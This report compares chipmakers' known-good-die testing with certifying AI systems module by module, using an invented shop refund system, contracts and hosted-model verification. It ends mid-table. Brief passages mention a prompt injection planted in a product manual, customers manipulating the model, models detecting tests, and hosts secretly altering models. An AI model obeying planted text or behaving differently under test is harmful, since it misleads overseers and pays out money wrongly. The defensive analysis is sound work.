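# Known-good-die testing as a model for certifying AI systems module by module

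## Chips built from several dies, and AI systems built from modules

Known-good-die testing means testing a bare chip to the quality that buyers would expect of the same chip in its own package. Chip manufacturers adopted it when they began putting several bare chips into one package, because one defective chip ruins everything packaged with it. AI developers now also build products from separately made parts, such as a language model from one company connected to a payment service from another. Evaluators would save a great deal of work if they could test each part once and rely on the result wherever the part was used. It is not yet settled whether this is possible for the safety of an AI system, but chipmakers have worked on their version of the problem for more than thirty years.

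### From wafer to package

A chip starts as a die, one of many identical rectangles on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. *Known Good Die* (McLellan, 2019) describes what usually happens next. The first test, called wafer sort, takes place while the wafer is still whole. A tester steps across the wafer and touches each die with a probe card, a jig whose needles or springs land on the die's contact pads. The tester marks failing dies with ink or, increasingly, records them in a database. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, which is called dicing, and the manufacturer throws the bad ones away. Assembly puts each remaining die into a package, which protects it and connects it to the outside world. The last step, final test, runs the full test program on the packaged part, so it checks the packaging work as well as the die. Processor makers often grade their parts by speed at this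 point and charge more for the fast ones.

Wafer sort can be a weaker test than final test. A probe card has different electrical characteristics from a package, so the tester may be unable to run the die at full speed, and tester time is expensive. A manufacturer that puts one die in each package can tolerate a weaker test. A bad die is worthless anyway, as McLellan points out, so missing one at wafer sort wastes only a package and the work of filling it. The manufacturer may sensibly run a one-second test program instead of a ten-second one, or, if nearly all its dies are good, skip wafer sort and let final test catch the failures.

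The calculation changes when a package holds several dies. *Chiplets*, an introduction from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes chiplets as small, specialised dies that work together in one package as a single system. Designers split a large chip into chiplets for several reasons. Defects are about equally dense everywhere on a wafer, so a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. The machines that print circuits cannot make a die much larger than 850 square millimetres. A split design can also use the newest, most expensive manufacturing process only for the circuits that benefit from it. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Exactly Are Chiplets And Heterogeneous Integration?* notes that "chiplet" has no well-accepted definition. Here it means any die designed to work with other dies in one package.

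A current example is AMD's MI455X, a processor for AI data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, it has eight compute dies stacked on two cache dies, which connect to two input-output dies and twelve stacks of memory dies.

If a bad die passes wafer sort and goes into a package like that, the manufacturer loses the good dies along with the package, the assembly work and perhaps a costly interposer, the slab of silicon that carries the wiring between dies. A test is worth running when it costs less per die than the share of bad dies multiplied by the loss that each one causes later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of dies are bad. If each bad die wastes a $2 package, a test is worth running only if it costs less than 10 cents per die. If each wastes $200 of other parts and labour, a $5 test is worth running.

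Rates, who worked for a supplier of bare dies, gives a fuller example in *Overcoming Technical and Business Issues Associated with System in Package Adoption*. The company made a package with one processor and two memory dies. For illustration, Rates assumes that each memory die accounts for 7 percent of the total cost and the processor for 30 percent, with the rest going on the substrate, assembly and testing. If one memory die failed at the end of the production line, the company would have to scrap a product that was, by cost, 93 percent sound. Rates argues that it is better to mount and test the processor first, and then add only memory dies that have already passed their own tests. Some assemblers can replace a bad die, but one common way of attaching dies needs an epoxy filling underneath that prevents replacement.

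Murphy, Abadir and Sandborn (1997) warned in *Economic Analysis of Test Process Flows for Multichip Modules* that full testing of bare dies may not always be cost-effective. By the inequality above, a test can cost more than the loss it prevents when the neighbouring dies are cheap or very few dies are bad. McLellan's conclusion that wafer sort is compulsory for packages with several dies, and has to be as good as the manufacturer can make it, is therefore a little too strong as a general rule.

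### The yield product

Yield is the share of manufactured units that work. If a package works only when every die in it works, and if the dies fail independently of one another (an assumption that needs its own examination), then the yield of the package is the product of the yields of its dies:

Y = y1 × y2 × ... × yn

Andrews, Carey and colleagues (1994) used this formula in *Consortia for Known Good Die (KGD)*, a study done for the US military at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. They put the chance that a die was good after ordinary wafer probing at 95 percent, even for very mature products. The chance that ten such dies are all good is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so about four packages in ten would be scrapped, not counting those spoiled in assembly. Raising each die from 95 to 99 percent raises the chance for all ten to about 90 percent. Chips sold in their own packages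 could approach 99.999 percent. The formula remains in use, and Tadayon's *Challenges and Opportunities in 3DIC Test* gives it for Intel's stacked chips.

Besides independence, the product depends on the assumption that a package works exactly when every die works and assembly introduces no faults. This assumption is easy to miss because it is so natural for chips. The package's designers justified it beforehand, when they decided what each die would do and how the dies would connect.

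### What "known good" first meant

Engineers were combining bare dies long before anyone spoke of chiplets. Military and space contractors built "hybrids", small ceramic boards that carried several simple dies, and *A Survey of Techniques for Producing Known Good Die* traces the supply of known good dies to that trade, more than fifteen years before the boom in multichip modules. Those modules, which mounted large, fast dies on a shared base, made the need for known good dies urgent. In *Known Good Die*, Gilg, who ran an industry consortium on bare dies, dates the term to the early 1990s, when companies were trying to move from hybrids to multichip modules for computers and consumer goods. *High-yield assembly of multichip modules through known-good IC's and effective test strategies* (Hagge and Wagner, December 1992) identified two strong influences on manufacturing yield: the quality of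 incoming parts and the choice of where in assembly to test. A 1993 survey, cited in New Electronics' *Return of the multichip*, found that the biggest barrier to multichip modules was the inability to pick out defective bare chips before assembly.

The term "known good die" originally had a narrow meaning. According to Gilg, it was a bare die with the same quality and reliability as the equivalent packaged chip. The draft industry standard that Andrews and colleagues reproduce is worded almost the same way, requiring known good dies to be "equivalent to or better than" their packaged counterparts in electrical performance and reliability. Both definitions compare the die with an individually sold chip of the same design. The standard guaranteed nothing about the module that a customer would build. Its preface left that to the buyer, who took on "a significant responsibility for the proper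 application" of the die.

Even the narrow target was hard to meet. About a decade later, Rates asked whether a "pretty darn good die" might do instead. New Electronics quotes the packaging analyst Jan Vardaman as asking, "after 30 years why are we still talking about known good die?" Makers of AI processors now test at several further points between wafer sort and final test. In *Test Insertions and Test Challenges for AI-HPC*, Hurtarte (2025) described the ambition on a slide as "Known Good Everything?"

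### A modular AI system

Many AI products are also assembled from parts. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, calls language models joined to outside components such as retrievers, agents and tools "compound AI systems". In this report, a module is any part of an AI system that someone can build and test separately, and a composed system is the working system made by connecting modules.

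"Module" is a broader term than "model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions in research papers, laws and standards and found the boundary between "model" and "system" very unclear. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the surroundings, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. A payment service with no trained parameters is therefore a module but not a model. A module can also be a system in its own right. For instance, the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically count as an AI system under EU law because it usually has some form of interface.

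In an invented but ordinary example, a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service system that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. A safety filter screens the message. A document retriever searches the shop's policies and product manuals and returns the best-matching passages. A language model takes in the message and the passages. It runs with a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that fits a general model to this shop's products and style. The model generates a reply and, if a refund seems due, a request to the payment tool. A second agent, built on another language model, checks both against the policy. The safety filter then screens the reply before it goes out, and the payment tool sends the money.

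To certify each module alone, an evaluator would remove it from this arrangement, give it test inputs and compare the results with written requirements. The evaluator would then issue a component certificate, which documents that the module met those requirements when tested by itself. The certificates for the shop's system might look like this.

| Module | What its certificate might state |
|---|---|
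| Language model | Follows instructions and refuses harmful requests at stated rates on a named test set |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Answers product questions correctly at a stated rate when loaded into a named model |
| Document retriever | Returns the right passage among its first five results for a stated share of test questions |
| Safety filter | Blocks a stated share of abusive messages and of replies that leak personal data |
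| Payment tool | Rejects every refund request above $200 and every request without a valid order number |
| Reviewing agent | Flags a stated share of the errors that testers planted in sample replies |

The adapter doesn't compare well to a die because it does nothing until someone loads it into a model. Its certificate therefore has to name a model. Another difficulty is that none of the six certificates covers what Sun and colleagues call the configuration, which includes the instructions that the shop gives to each model, the order in which the modules run and the list of who may call the payment tool.

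### Which claims follow from the certificates

Given the certificates and a description of how the modules connect, the evaluator must determine which claims about the composed system follow from the certificates by reasoning alone and which need further evidence, such as a test of the whole system. The yield product for a chip package is based on the assumption that good dies, properly assembled, make a good package, but whether the equivalent assumption holds for AI systems is in dispute.

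Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that component tests alone cannot establish what an AI agent does over a whole task. They mapped 262 papers on the testing and assurance of such systems, and on their reading, failures often come from the way planners, memory, tools and users interact over many steps. A test suite could exercise every tool call separately and still miss calls that run in the wrong order. They say they did not grade the quality of the studies, and they still see a use for component tests on parts whose outputs depend stably on their inputs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats a faulty function call as a hazard of the component, and collusion between agents as a hazard of the system that only end-to-end evaluation can address.

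The shop's payment tool shows how similar the two sorts of claim can be. The tool is certified to reject every request above $200. If the certificate is right and the tool is the only route to the shop's money, the composed system will never send more than $200 in one payment, whatever the language model generates and whatever the reviewing agent lets through. The evaluator can assert this without running the system. But the certificate does not guarantee that no customer will receive more than $200 for one order. The language model might request $150 for the broken kettle and another $150 after a second complaint about the same order. Both requests carry a valid order number and fall under the limit, so the tool pays both without violating its certificate. The reviewing agent may find nothing wrong with either if it sees one request at a time. The $300 refund is a composed behaviour that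 no module showed in its own test.

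## The case for testing every part before assembly

Although no test of a single module would have caught the $300 refund, there is still a case for the shop to test all six modules before connecting them. A system with a bad part rarely works well, and a fault is easiest to find while the part is still on its own. The case is strongest in chip manufacture, where engineers can measure both how good a test is and how much money it saves.

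### How testers show that a die is good

A tester's probe card touches only the contact pads of a die, and most of the circuitry lies far from any pad, so designers build test circuitry into the chip. A chip holds its intermediate results in one-bit memory cells scattered across the circuit. For scan testing, designers add wiring that links these cells into long chains. The tester shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into a chain, runs the circuit for one or two clock cycles, shifts the result out, and compares it with the expected result.

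Software generates the test patterns from a list of possible faults, which it draws up according to a fault model. In the oldest model, the stuck-at model, a connection is permanently 0 or permanently 1. For example, an AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so to find out whether its output is stuck at 0, the tester sets both inputs to 1 and checks whether the output is 1. In a delay fault, the gate gives the right answer too late for the next clock tick, so the tester has to make the signal change and then sample it at the chip's operating speed. Both models mostly cover faults at the inputs and outputs of cells, the small standard circuits from which designers compose a chip. Gandhi, in *Beyond traditional ATPG*, an article for the chip designer Arm, warns that a growing number of defects occur inside the cells. To catch these, cell-aware software analyzes the transistors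 in each cell, finds the inputs that would expose a break or a short circuit there, and adds those inputs to the patterns.

Fault coverage is the share of listed faults that the test patterns detect. Higher coverage takes more tester time. Shifting 10,000 patterns through a chain of 1,000 cells at 100 million clock cycles per second takes a tenth of a second per die, and the last few faults tend to need the most patterns.

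A chip can also test itself. *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) describes the usual form of built-in self-test, in which one circuit on the die generates pseudo-random patterns and another compresses the responses into a signature of 16 to 64 bits. The die passes if its signature matches the one engineers computed beforehand for a fault-free chip. A faulty die can produce the right signature by accident, but with 16 bits the chance is only about 1 in 65,000. A larger worry is that the self-test circuit may itself be faulty, since it is made on the same production line as the rest of the chip. In the paper's example, with 90 percent yield and 95 percent fault coverage, allowing for this raises the number of faulty chips per million that pass from 5,254 to 5,569. With a new manufacturing process, the increase can exceed 100 percent.

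Some dies work when new but fail within months. Burn-in screens these out by running dies hot, usually at raised voltage, until the weak ones fail. It is routine for packaged chips but awkward for bare dies. Rates describes one method in which workers load each cut die face down into a reusable carrier, whose contacts scrub through the oxide on the die's pads. The effort is worthwhile for packages with many dies, because if 3 percent of dies fail early in service, about a quarter of ten-die packages will contain at least one that does.

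Burn-in is expensive, so manufacturers prefer to reserve it for suspicious dies, which they identify with statistical screens. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap's *Test Technology* (2023), an industry planning document, describes several of these screens. Part average testing sets the limits for a die from the measurements of other dies in its group. Suppose the specification allows a current of 50 milliamps, and a die draws 40 while the others in its group draw 20. The die is within specification but is still rejected or sent for burn-in. Another screen compares each die with its neighbours on the wafer, and a common rule treats a die that passes its own tests as a risk if many of its neighbours fail.

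All this can happen before the wafer is sawn, and sawing does damage. Manufacturers grind wafers from 775 micrometres down to 100 or less to shorten signal paths, which leaves the dies prone to cracking. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Need For KGD Drives Singulated Die Screening*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne recalls a timing circuit whose performance shifted for no apparent reason between wafer sort and final test. The cause was a machine that pushed dies off their backing tape with three prongs instead of four. The unsupported corner dipped, and sometimes the die hit the next one.

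Some makers of powerful processors therefore test each die again after cutting. Each cut die sits on its own small block, which liquid can heat or cool within moments. Processors heat up quickly during testing, and the large metal plate beneath a whole wafer responds too slowly to keep one die at a steady temperature. With the faster control, engineers can run the full final test on a bare die at realistic speeds and voltages. Intel has tested cut dies in production for ten years. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises*, Advantest, which sells the equipment, concedes that the method "has found limited adoption" since about 2015, though interest is growing as AI chips run hotter.

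Semiconductor Engineering gives a quality target of 10 defective parts per million for these dies, which means 99.999 percent must be good. Andrews and colleagues gave the same figure in 1994 for individually packaged chips, so the industry now asks bare dies to meet roughly the standard that the term "known good" always implied.

### From coverage to escapes

The standard way to calculate how much test coverage such a target requires is a formula that Williams and Brown published in 1981. *Modeling Test Escape Rate as a Function of Multiple Coverages* (Butler, Carulli and Saxena, 2008) calls it the long-standing "gold standard" for estimating test escapes, then extends it to several overlapping tests.

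Suppose that a die has n possible faults, and that each is present with the same small probability p, independently of the rest. A die is good if it has none of them, so the yield is

Y = (1 − p)^n

The test can detect m of the n faults, so its coverage is T = m/n. A die that passes certainly has none of those m faults. It is good if it also has none of the n − m faults that the test cannot detect, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(n − m), which equals Y^(1 − T). The defect level, meaning the share of bad dies among those that passed, is therefore

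defect level = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

Without testing, T is 0 and the defect level equals the share of bad dies on the wafer. Perfect coverage reduces the defect level to zero.

If ten dies, each from a process with 80 percent yield, go into one package and assembly is perfect, the yield product gives a probability of (Y^(1 − T))^10 that the package is good.

| Coverage of the die test | Bad dies among those that pass | Packages with ten good dies |
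|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 10.6% | 33% |
| 95% | 1.1% | 89% |
| 99% | 0.22% | 98% |

Testing dies before assembly moves the losses to a stage where they cost less, though it does not improve any die. A manufacturer with no die test assembles 100 packages from 1,000 dies, and about 11 of them work. With 95 percent test coverage, it discards about 190 dies and assembles 81 packages from the rest, and about 72 of those work.

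By the same formula, reaching 10 defective parts per million from 80 percent yield would take 99.9955 percent coverage. De Sousa (2000), in *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*, argues that such demands have caused needless panic. Faults come in clusters, so a bad die often has several, and the test needs to detect only one to reject it. Under de Sousa's revised model, manufacturers can leave about ten times as much of a chip untested for the same defect level, if the average number of faults per chip is held constant. If the yield is held at 80 percent instead, the same equations give a factor of only about 2.6, so the required coverage is still very high.

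De Sousa's other criticism matters more for anyone who wants to use the formula elsewhere. T should be the coverage of real faults, each weighted by how often it occurs, but engineers measure the coverage of a list of faults. A test with 100 percent stuck-at coverage can still miss kinds of fault that aren't on the list, so the formula is exact only if the list is right.

### When a full die test pays

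Even for chips, the argument for testing every part stops short of testing each one exhaustively. Two cost models from 1997 compared the alternatives. Murphy and colleagues simulated modules built from known good dies and modules built from dies with only a wafer test, varying the size and number of dies, the extra cost of full testing, and the cost and success rate of replacing bad dies after assembly. In *To KGD or not to KGD*, Spletter and Reber (1997) analyzed a 486 computer that Seiko-Epson fit into the PC card format, and a hypothetical Pentium successor. They looked for the break-even premium, at which buying known good dies costs as much as buying ordinary ones and repairing the modules that fail.

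How thoroughly a die should be tested before assembly depends partly on whether it can be replaced afterwards. If a technician can swap out a bad die, a missed defect wastes one die and some labour, and a cheap wafer test may be enough. Most advanced packages today do not allow such a repair. A stack of the high-bandwidth memory used beside AI processors can hold more than a dozen chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* points out that one unrecoverable defect in one die ruins the stack. Teradyne (2026) expects the average data-centre processor to sell for about $28,000 by 2030 and calls the testing of cut dies, stacks and part-built modules "not optional". Teradyne sells testers, but its reasoning rests on a test costing less than the loss it prevents.

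Still, more testing saves money only up to a point. In *CATCH*, Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025) modelled a processor split into 16 side-by-side chiplets, made with a new manufacturing process that produced many defects. Of the test coverages they tried, 50 percent was the most expensive because so many assembled systems had to be scrapped. The cheapest was 95 percent, beyond which the extra tester time cost more than it saved. For memory stacks, Leong, the marketing chief of the probe-card maker FormFactor, writes that a full known-good-die test of every memory die is often not economically feasible, and uses the term "Good Enough Die" instead.

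*Optimizing Scan Test Economics Trade-Offs in Homogeneous 3D SICs via Cost Modeling* (Iaria, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) uses six months of production data for a car chip made by STMicroelectronics to simulate stacking it four and eight layers high. It compares the cost of applying different numbers of scan patterns at wafer test, given that later tests would apply the complete set. The cheapest choice was 54 percent of the patterns for a chip in its own package and 55 or 56 percent for the stacks, where total costs fell by a little over 3 percent compared with applying them all. Stacking required surprisingly little extra wafer testing because the first patterns catch most of the defects, so leaving out the last ones lets few bad dies through.

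The stacks made more difference when the researchers put the patterns for the likeliest faults first. The best share was then 8 percent for a single die, 16 percent for an eight-layer stack with a test after each layer, and 23 percent for an eight-layer stack with no test until the end. So the right depth of a part's test depends on what its failure would destroy and on what tests come later. (Real stacks may differ from simulated ones, and the result holds for a cost structure in which silicon and packaging dominate.)

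### The argument applied to AI modules

The most persuasive reason to test the parts of an AI system first is that it makes faults easier to locate. Suppose a shop's system tells a customer that a kettle has a two-year guarantee when it doesn't. The retriever may have returned the policy for another product, the adapter may have taught the model the wrong guarantee, or the model may have ignored a correct passage. In any case, the reviewing agent let the error through. An engineer who sees only the final reply has to work out which of these happened. If the retriever had failed its own test the week before, on questions with known correct passages, the engineer would not have had to work this out.

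Testing parts also allows evaluators to reuse results. If the language model and its adapter count as one part, the shop's system has five. Three candidates for each part would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible systems. Testing every system would take 243 evaluations, while testing every part would take 15, and a second shop with the same requirements could reuse those 15 results. This reduces the work only to the extent that the results remain informative when a part is used in a new system. But even weakly informative results would let an evaluator drop the worst candidates early and reserve whole-system tests for the remaining combinations.

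The claim that a bad part spoils the system is less true of AI systems than of chip packages. A chip package usually has no spare for a dead processor die, but the parts of an AI system often overlap in function. A mediocre safety filter, for example, may do little harm if the model behind it already refuses abusive requests. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against using a module in a role that depends on what it failed at, and weaker evidence against using it in other roles.

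The comparison with chips also makes the economic case for testing every module look stronger than it is. Unlike a manufacturer with a bad die in a finished package, a developer who finds a bad retriever can usually replace it in an afternoon without losing any other modules. In the terms of the 1997 cost models, repair is cheap, and when repair is cheap, full testing of parts often costs more than it saves. But the developer can't undo harm done between release and discovery, such as money paid out, personal data leaked, or a customer misled. An AI developer should therefore set the depth of a module test by the harm that an undetected fault could do in use. That may justify a very thorough test for the payment tool, but probably not for a module that only chooses the greeting.

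### Module tests that resemble die tests

The AI tests most similar to die tests so far check whether a hosted copy of a model runs correctly. When a company publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, anyone can run the model, but many customers rent it from a third-party host because the hardware is expensive. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it.

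Moonshot's remedy was a public test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the program sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It looks at how each reply ends and at the tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, like the shop's refund requests to its payment tool. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 test replies with no formatting errors. The article's writer then ran the same weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and called the first result "broken". In 2026, Moonshot released a broader version of the test with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents this version as a way for users to verify that a host's set-up is accurate. The test's published reference scores cover reading text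 in images, competition mathematics and questions about pictures.

This is very like a die test, with many nominally identical units, a trusted reference, a fixed set of inputs and a comparison. Other researchers condense a model's behaviour into something short, which is even closer to the signature in a chip's self-test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a fingerprint from single-token answers to everyday questions (a token is a word or piece of a word). The auditor needs at most a few hundred tokens of output and no access to the weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats the same problem as checking whether a hosted model behaves like a trusted reference "under a stated configuration", and notes that the model name a host advertises is only a claim.

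In scan testing, a good die gives the same response to the same pattern every time, but a good language model may give different responses to the same input. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. Small differences in the order of arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. An auditor therefore has to check whether the outputs are as close to the reference as those of repeated honest runs would be. This works well when the auditor can control the randomness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that compares outputs with those of a trusted copy given the same random seed. It needs at most 300 tokens to detect a model whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits each, and it ranks a compressed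 copy as more suspicious than a faithful one more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Manufacturing defects and design faults

The main objection to applying die testing to AI is that die tests and AI safety tests look for different kinds of fault. A die test detects manufacturing defects in individual dies, such as a speck of dust, a broken wire or a crack from the saw. De Sousa traces the bad chips that reach customers to the same manufacturing defects that lower the yield. Engineers check the design separately, by simulation and on early samples, before mass production begins, and the die test takes it as correct. The expected responses in a scan test come from the design, so if the designers made a chip that multiplies wrongly, the wrong product is the expected response, and every well-made die passes.

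Copies of a model have almost no manufacturing defects, because a computer can copy the weights exactly and confirm in moments that the copy matches. If the shop's language model approves refunds for anyone who claims to be the manager, every copy does too, so testing a second copy reveals nothing new. Nearly all the faults that worry AI evaluators are like this one. They come from training, so a chipmaker would call them design faults.

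The case for testing every part before assembly is considerably weaker for language models, because the Williams-Brown formula has no usable inputs. Y is the share of good units in a population, and for identical copies that share is either all or none. T is the share of a fault list that the test detects, and nobody has a list of the faults a language model might have. If a model refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in a test set, that figure does not measure how many of its possible faults the test covers, so it can't be used to calculate an escape rate. Unlike a die, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

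Testing parts early still makes sense despite this objection, because an engineer can find design faults in a retriever by testing it alone. But the defect level on a die's certificate has no equivalent for a module, because it is a measured or modelled rate for a population of dies, and a module's test result is a set of findings about one design.

### Whether altered copies supply the variation

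Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI products seldom run an untouched copy of a model. Hosts compress models, companies fine-tune them, and every application adds its own instructions. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes another method for checking hosted models, notes that a host might make the same kinds of changes in secret by cutting the numerical precision, fine-tuning the model to introduce a bias, or inserting a hidden prompt. Perhaps these changes can cause defects in individual copies of a model, as dust on a wafer does in individual chips.

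The reply is largely right for compression and faulty serving, since both cause unwanted variation and there is a reference to compare against. The software developer Willison observes that most labs release weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave compression and format conversion to others. Willison adds that even knowing which compression a host uses may not be enough to predict how the model will perform, and proposes a shared conformance suite, which is the same idea as a die test.

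Even there, the two cases differ in two ways. First, dust lands at random, but a host's mistake affects every request that passes through the same set-up. It therefore makes sense to test the deployment each time its software or hardware changes, and pointless to test a statistical sample of copies within it. Second, a departure from the reference is not always a defect. Compression may change the wording of many answers without making any of them worse, or it may leave most answers alone and damage the refusals. A fingerprint shows that something changed, but the evaluator needs other tests to learn whether the change matters.

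The reply fails for fine-tuning. The shop bought its adapter to change the model's behavior, so a comparison with the original model would flag the intended changes as faults. The evaluator has to judge the altered model against written requirements, as with any new design. The same applies to the shop's own instructions to the model. The original is the right reference again only when somebody adds an adapter or a prompt without permission. Even then, a faithful copy inherits the original's design faults, so a host can pass the fidelity test while running a model that leaks personal data, if the model also leaks it on its developer's own servers.

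Fine-tuned models might behave like dies from a wafer in one setting, where a company produces thousands of adapters by one automated recipe, each for a different shop. If 5 percent of the adapters weaken the model's refusals, and a quick test catches 90 percent of those and rejects no good ones, then 955 out of 1,000 adapters pass and 5 of these are bad, a defect level of about 0.5 percent. The calculation is sound and doesn't require a list of faults. But the company would have to know both percentages, and it could learn them only by examining a sample of adapters with a much better test than the quick one.

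## The case for certifying parts under stated conditions

The shop's payment tool passed its test but still paid out $300 on one order, because its certificate covered only single payments. One remedy is to keep testing modules separately but have the evaluator list both the module's guarantees and its assumptions about its surroundings on the certificate. Software engineers call this pair of statements a contract. Whoever assembles the system checks that each module's assumptions hold there and, if they do, can rely on the guarantees without testing the whole system.

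### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists draw conclusions from contracts by assume-guarantee reasoning. Its basic claim, which *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes as ⟨A, M, P⟩, is that property P holds whenever module M runs in surroundings that satisfy assumption A. The simplest rule joins two such claims:

1. M1 ensures P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
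2. M2 ensures A in any surroundings.
3. Therefore M1 and M2 together ensure P.

An evaluator can check the first line without M2 and the second without M1. Separate checks also reduce the checking needed, because two modules with 1,000 possible states each can have a million joint states, while checking each module separately covers about 2,000.

A module satisfies its contract if every possible behaviour of the module meets the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. The contract does not restrict what the module does when the assumption is false.

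The rule above needs a module like M2 that assumes nothing. Often each module assumes something about the other, and the reasoning can then be circular. Suppose the shop's language model guarantees to send a refund request if the reviewing agent approves it, and the reviewing agent guarantees to approve the request if the model sends it. A system in which both modules wait forever satisfies both contracts, so the contracts don't ensure that the customer gets the refund. Circular reasoning can be sound if it proceeds one time step at a time. If each module meets its guarantee unconditionally at the first step, and at every later step provided that the other has met its guarantee at all earlier steps, then neither can be the first to fail.

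One contract refines another if it guarantees at least as much without assuming more. For example, the payment tool's contract might assume eight-digit order numbers and guarantee that no payment exceeds $200. A new tool that accepts any order number and never pays more than $150 has a contract that refines the old one, so the shop can install it without rechecking any argument based on the old contract. If the old contract had also guaranteed to pay every valid request up to $200, the new contract would not refine it, because the new tool does not pay requests above $150.

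### Rushby's proposal for aircraft software

In *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA, Rushby (2001) asked whether contracts could support the certification of aircraft software. Aircraft makers had traditionally given each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. To save money, they were starting to run several functions on shared computers, and they hoped to certify a program once and use it in many aircraft. But regulators certified aircraft only as a whole.

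Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, begins with a strong argument against modular certification. Concorde's tyres had well-understood interfaces with the rest of the aircraft: they carried its weight on the runway and gave off heat when the wheels folded away. But a disintegrating tyre could pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and no ordinary description of the interfaces included that. The same tyre might pose no such hazard on another aircraft, so an evaluator has to examine it in place. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. Certification has to show that things work and also that they cannot go badly wrong when other things already have.

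Rushby therefore settles for the narrower aim of certifying programs that share computers within a given aircraft, each under assumptions about the others. This requires the shared platform to keep a failed program from damaging the others, which Rushby calls partitioning. A failed program must not be able to overwrite another's data, take its processor time or cut off its messages. The platform has to enforce these limits because a failed program may not stay within them. A failed program can then affect others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly, and contracts can cover both.

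The contracts also have to cover failure. An engine's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, so the reverser's contract must specify what it does when the data stop or become corrupt. Rushby ranks guarantees by level, with normal operation at level 0 and weaker guarantees at higher numbers. If a program has internal faults of level 2, and all its neighbours deliver guarantees of level 2 or better, it must also deliver level 2 or better. This prevents a "domino effect", in which one program's failure weakens another, which then weakens the first further. The requirement rules out some seemingly careful designs, such as a program that waits for confirmation that its message arrived, because it will stall if the recipient has failed.

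Partitioning is harder in the shop's system. The language model reads the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved passages as one text. If a supplier has planted the sentence "refund this customer in full" in a product manual, the model may obey it. Harm then crosses an interface meant only for information, much as a piece of tyre reaches a fuel tank. Developers have no reliable way to partition text inside a model, but they can limit what the model can do after reading it. *Compositional Assurance*, a later set of slides by Rushby, describes platforms that guarantee some system properties without any cooperation from the parts, which may be "faulty or actively malicious". It is sensible to treat a language model that reads strangers' messages as such a part.

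### Contracts for the shop

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that nobody receives more than $200 in refunds on one order unless a member of staff has approved the higher total. Three of its modules might have these contracts:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Document retriever | The library holds only documents that the shop has checked | Returns the right passage for 97 percent of questions like those in its test |
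| Language model | The passages include the policy that applies | Requests the correct refund in 99 percent of conversations like those in its test |
| Payment tool | Only staff can write to the approval record, and the ledger lists every earlier refund | Pays only if refunds on the order total $200 or less, or if the record holds an approval for the higher total |

The platform has a contract too. It gives no module except the payment tool access to the shop's money, lets only staff accounts write approvals, and enters each refund in the ledger before the tool considers another. The system guarantee then follows in four steps:

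1. Refunds leave only through the payment tool, because no other module can reach the money.
2. The tool adds each new request to the earlier refunds on that order. The ledger is complete, so the total is correct.
3. If the total exceeds $200, the tool looks for an approval. Only staff can write approvals, so any approval that it finds came from a member of staff.
4. Therefore no order's refunds exceed $200 without staff approval.

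The second $150 refund for the broken kettle would now need a person's approval. The argument doesn't depend on the contracts of the retriever or the language model, so the conclusion holds even if the retriever returns nonsense and a customer has manipulated the model into requesting $5,000. Where possible, an important guarantee should depend only on the platform and on modules simple enough for an evaluator to check completely. The language model's contract matters for a different claim, that customers receive the refunds they are due.

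The assumption about the approval record is the most likely to fail. If approvals pile up after Christmas, the shop might let the reviewing agent write them as well. The payment tool would still work as it did in its test, but an approval would no longer show that a person agreed, and a customer who could fool the reviewing agent could get any sum. The assumption about the ledger can fail less visibly. If two requests arrive together and the tool checks both before the platform records either, the shop pays $300 again.

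Someone also had to think of the total per order before writing it into a contract. Contracts help an evaluator establish a chosen guarantee, but they don't help find guarantees the shop forgot to ask for.

### Contracts on an agent's actions

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) build similar checks for language-model agents by placing a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker enforces contracts, which are logical formulas about the sequence of tool calls, and blocks any proposed call that would break one. One example contract forbids any refund that comes before an approval or exceeds $42. If an agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the checker blocks the call and returns an error message.

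They tested the checker on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% |
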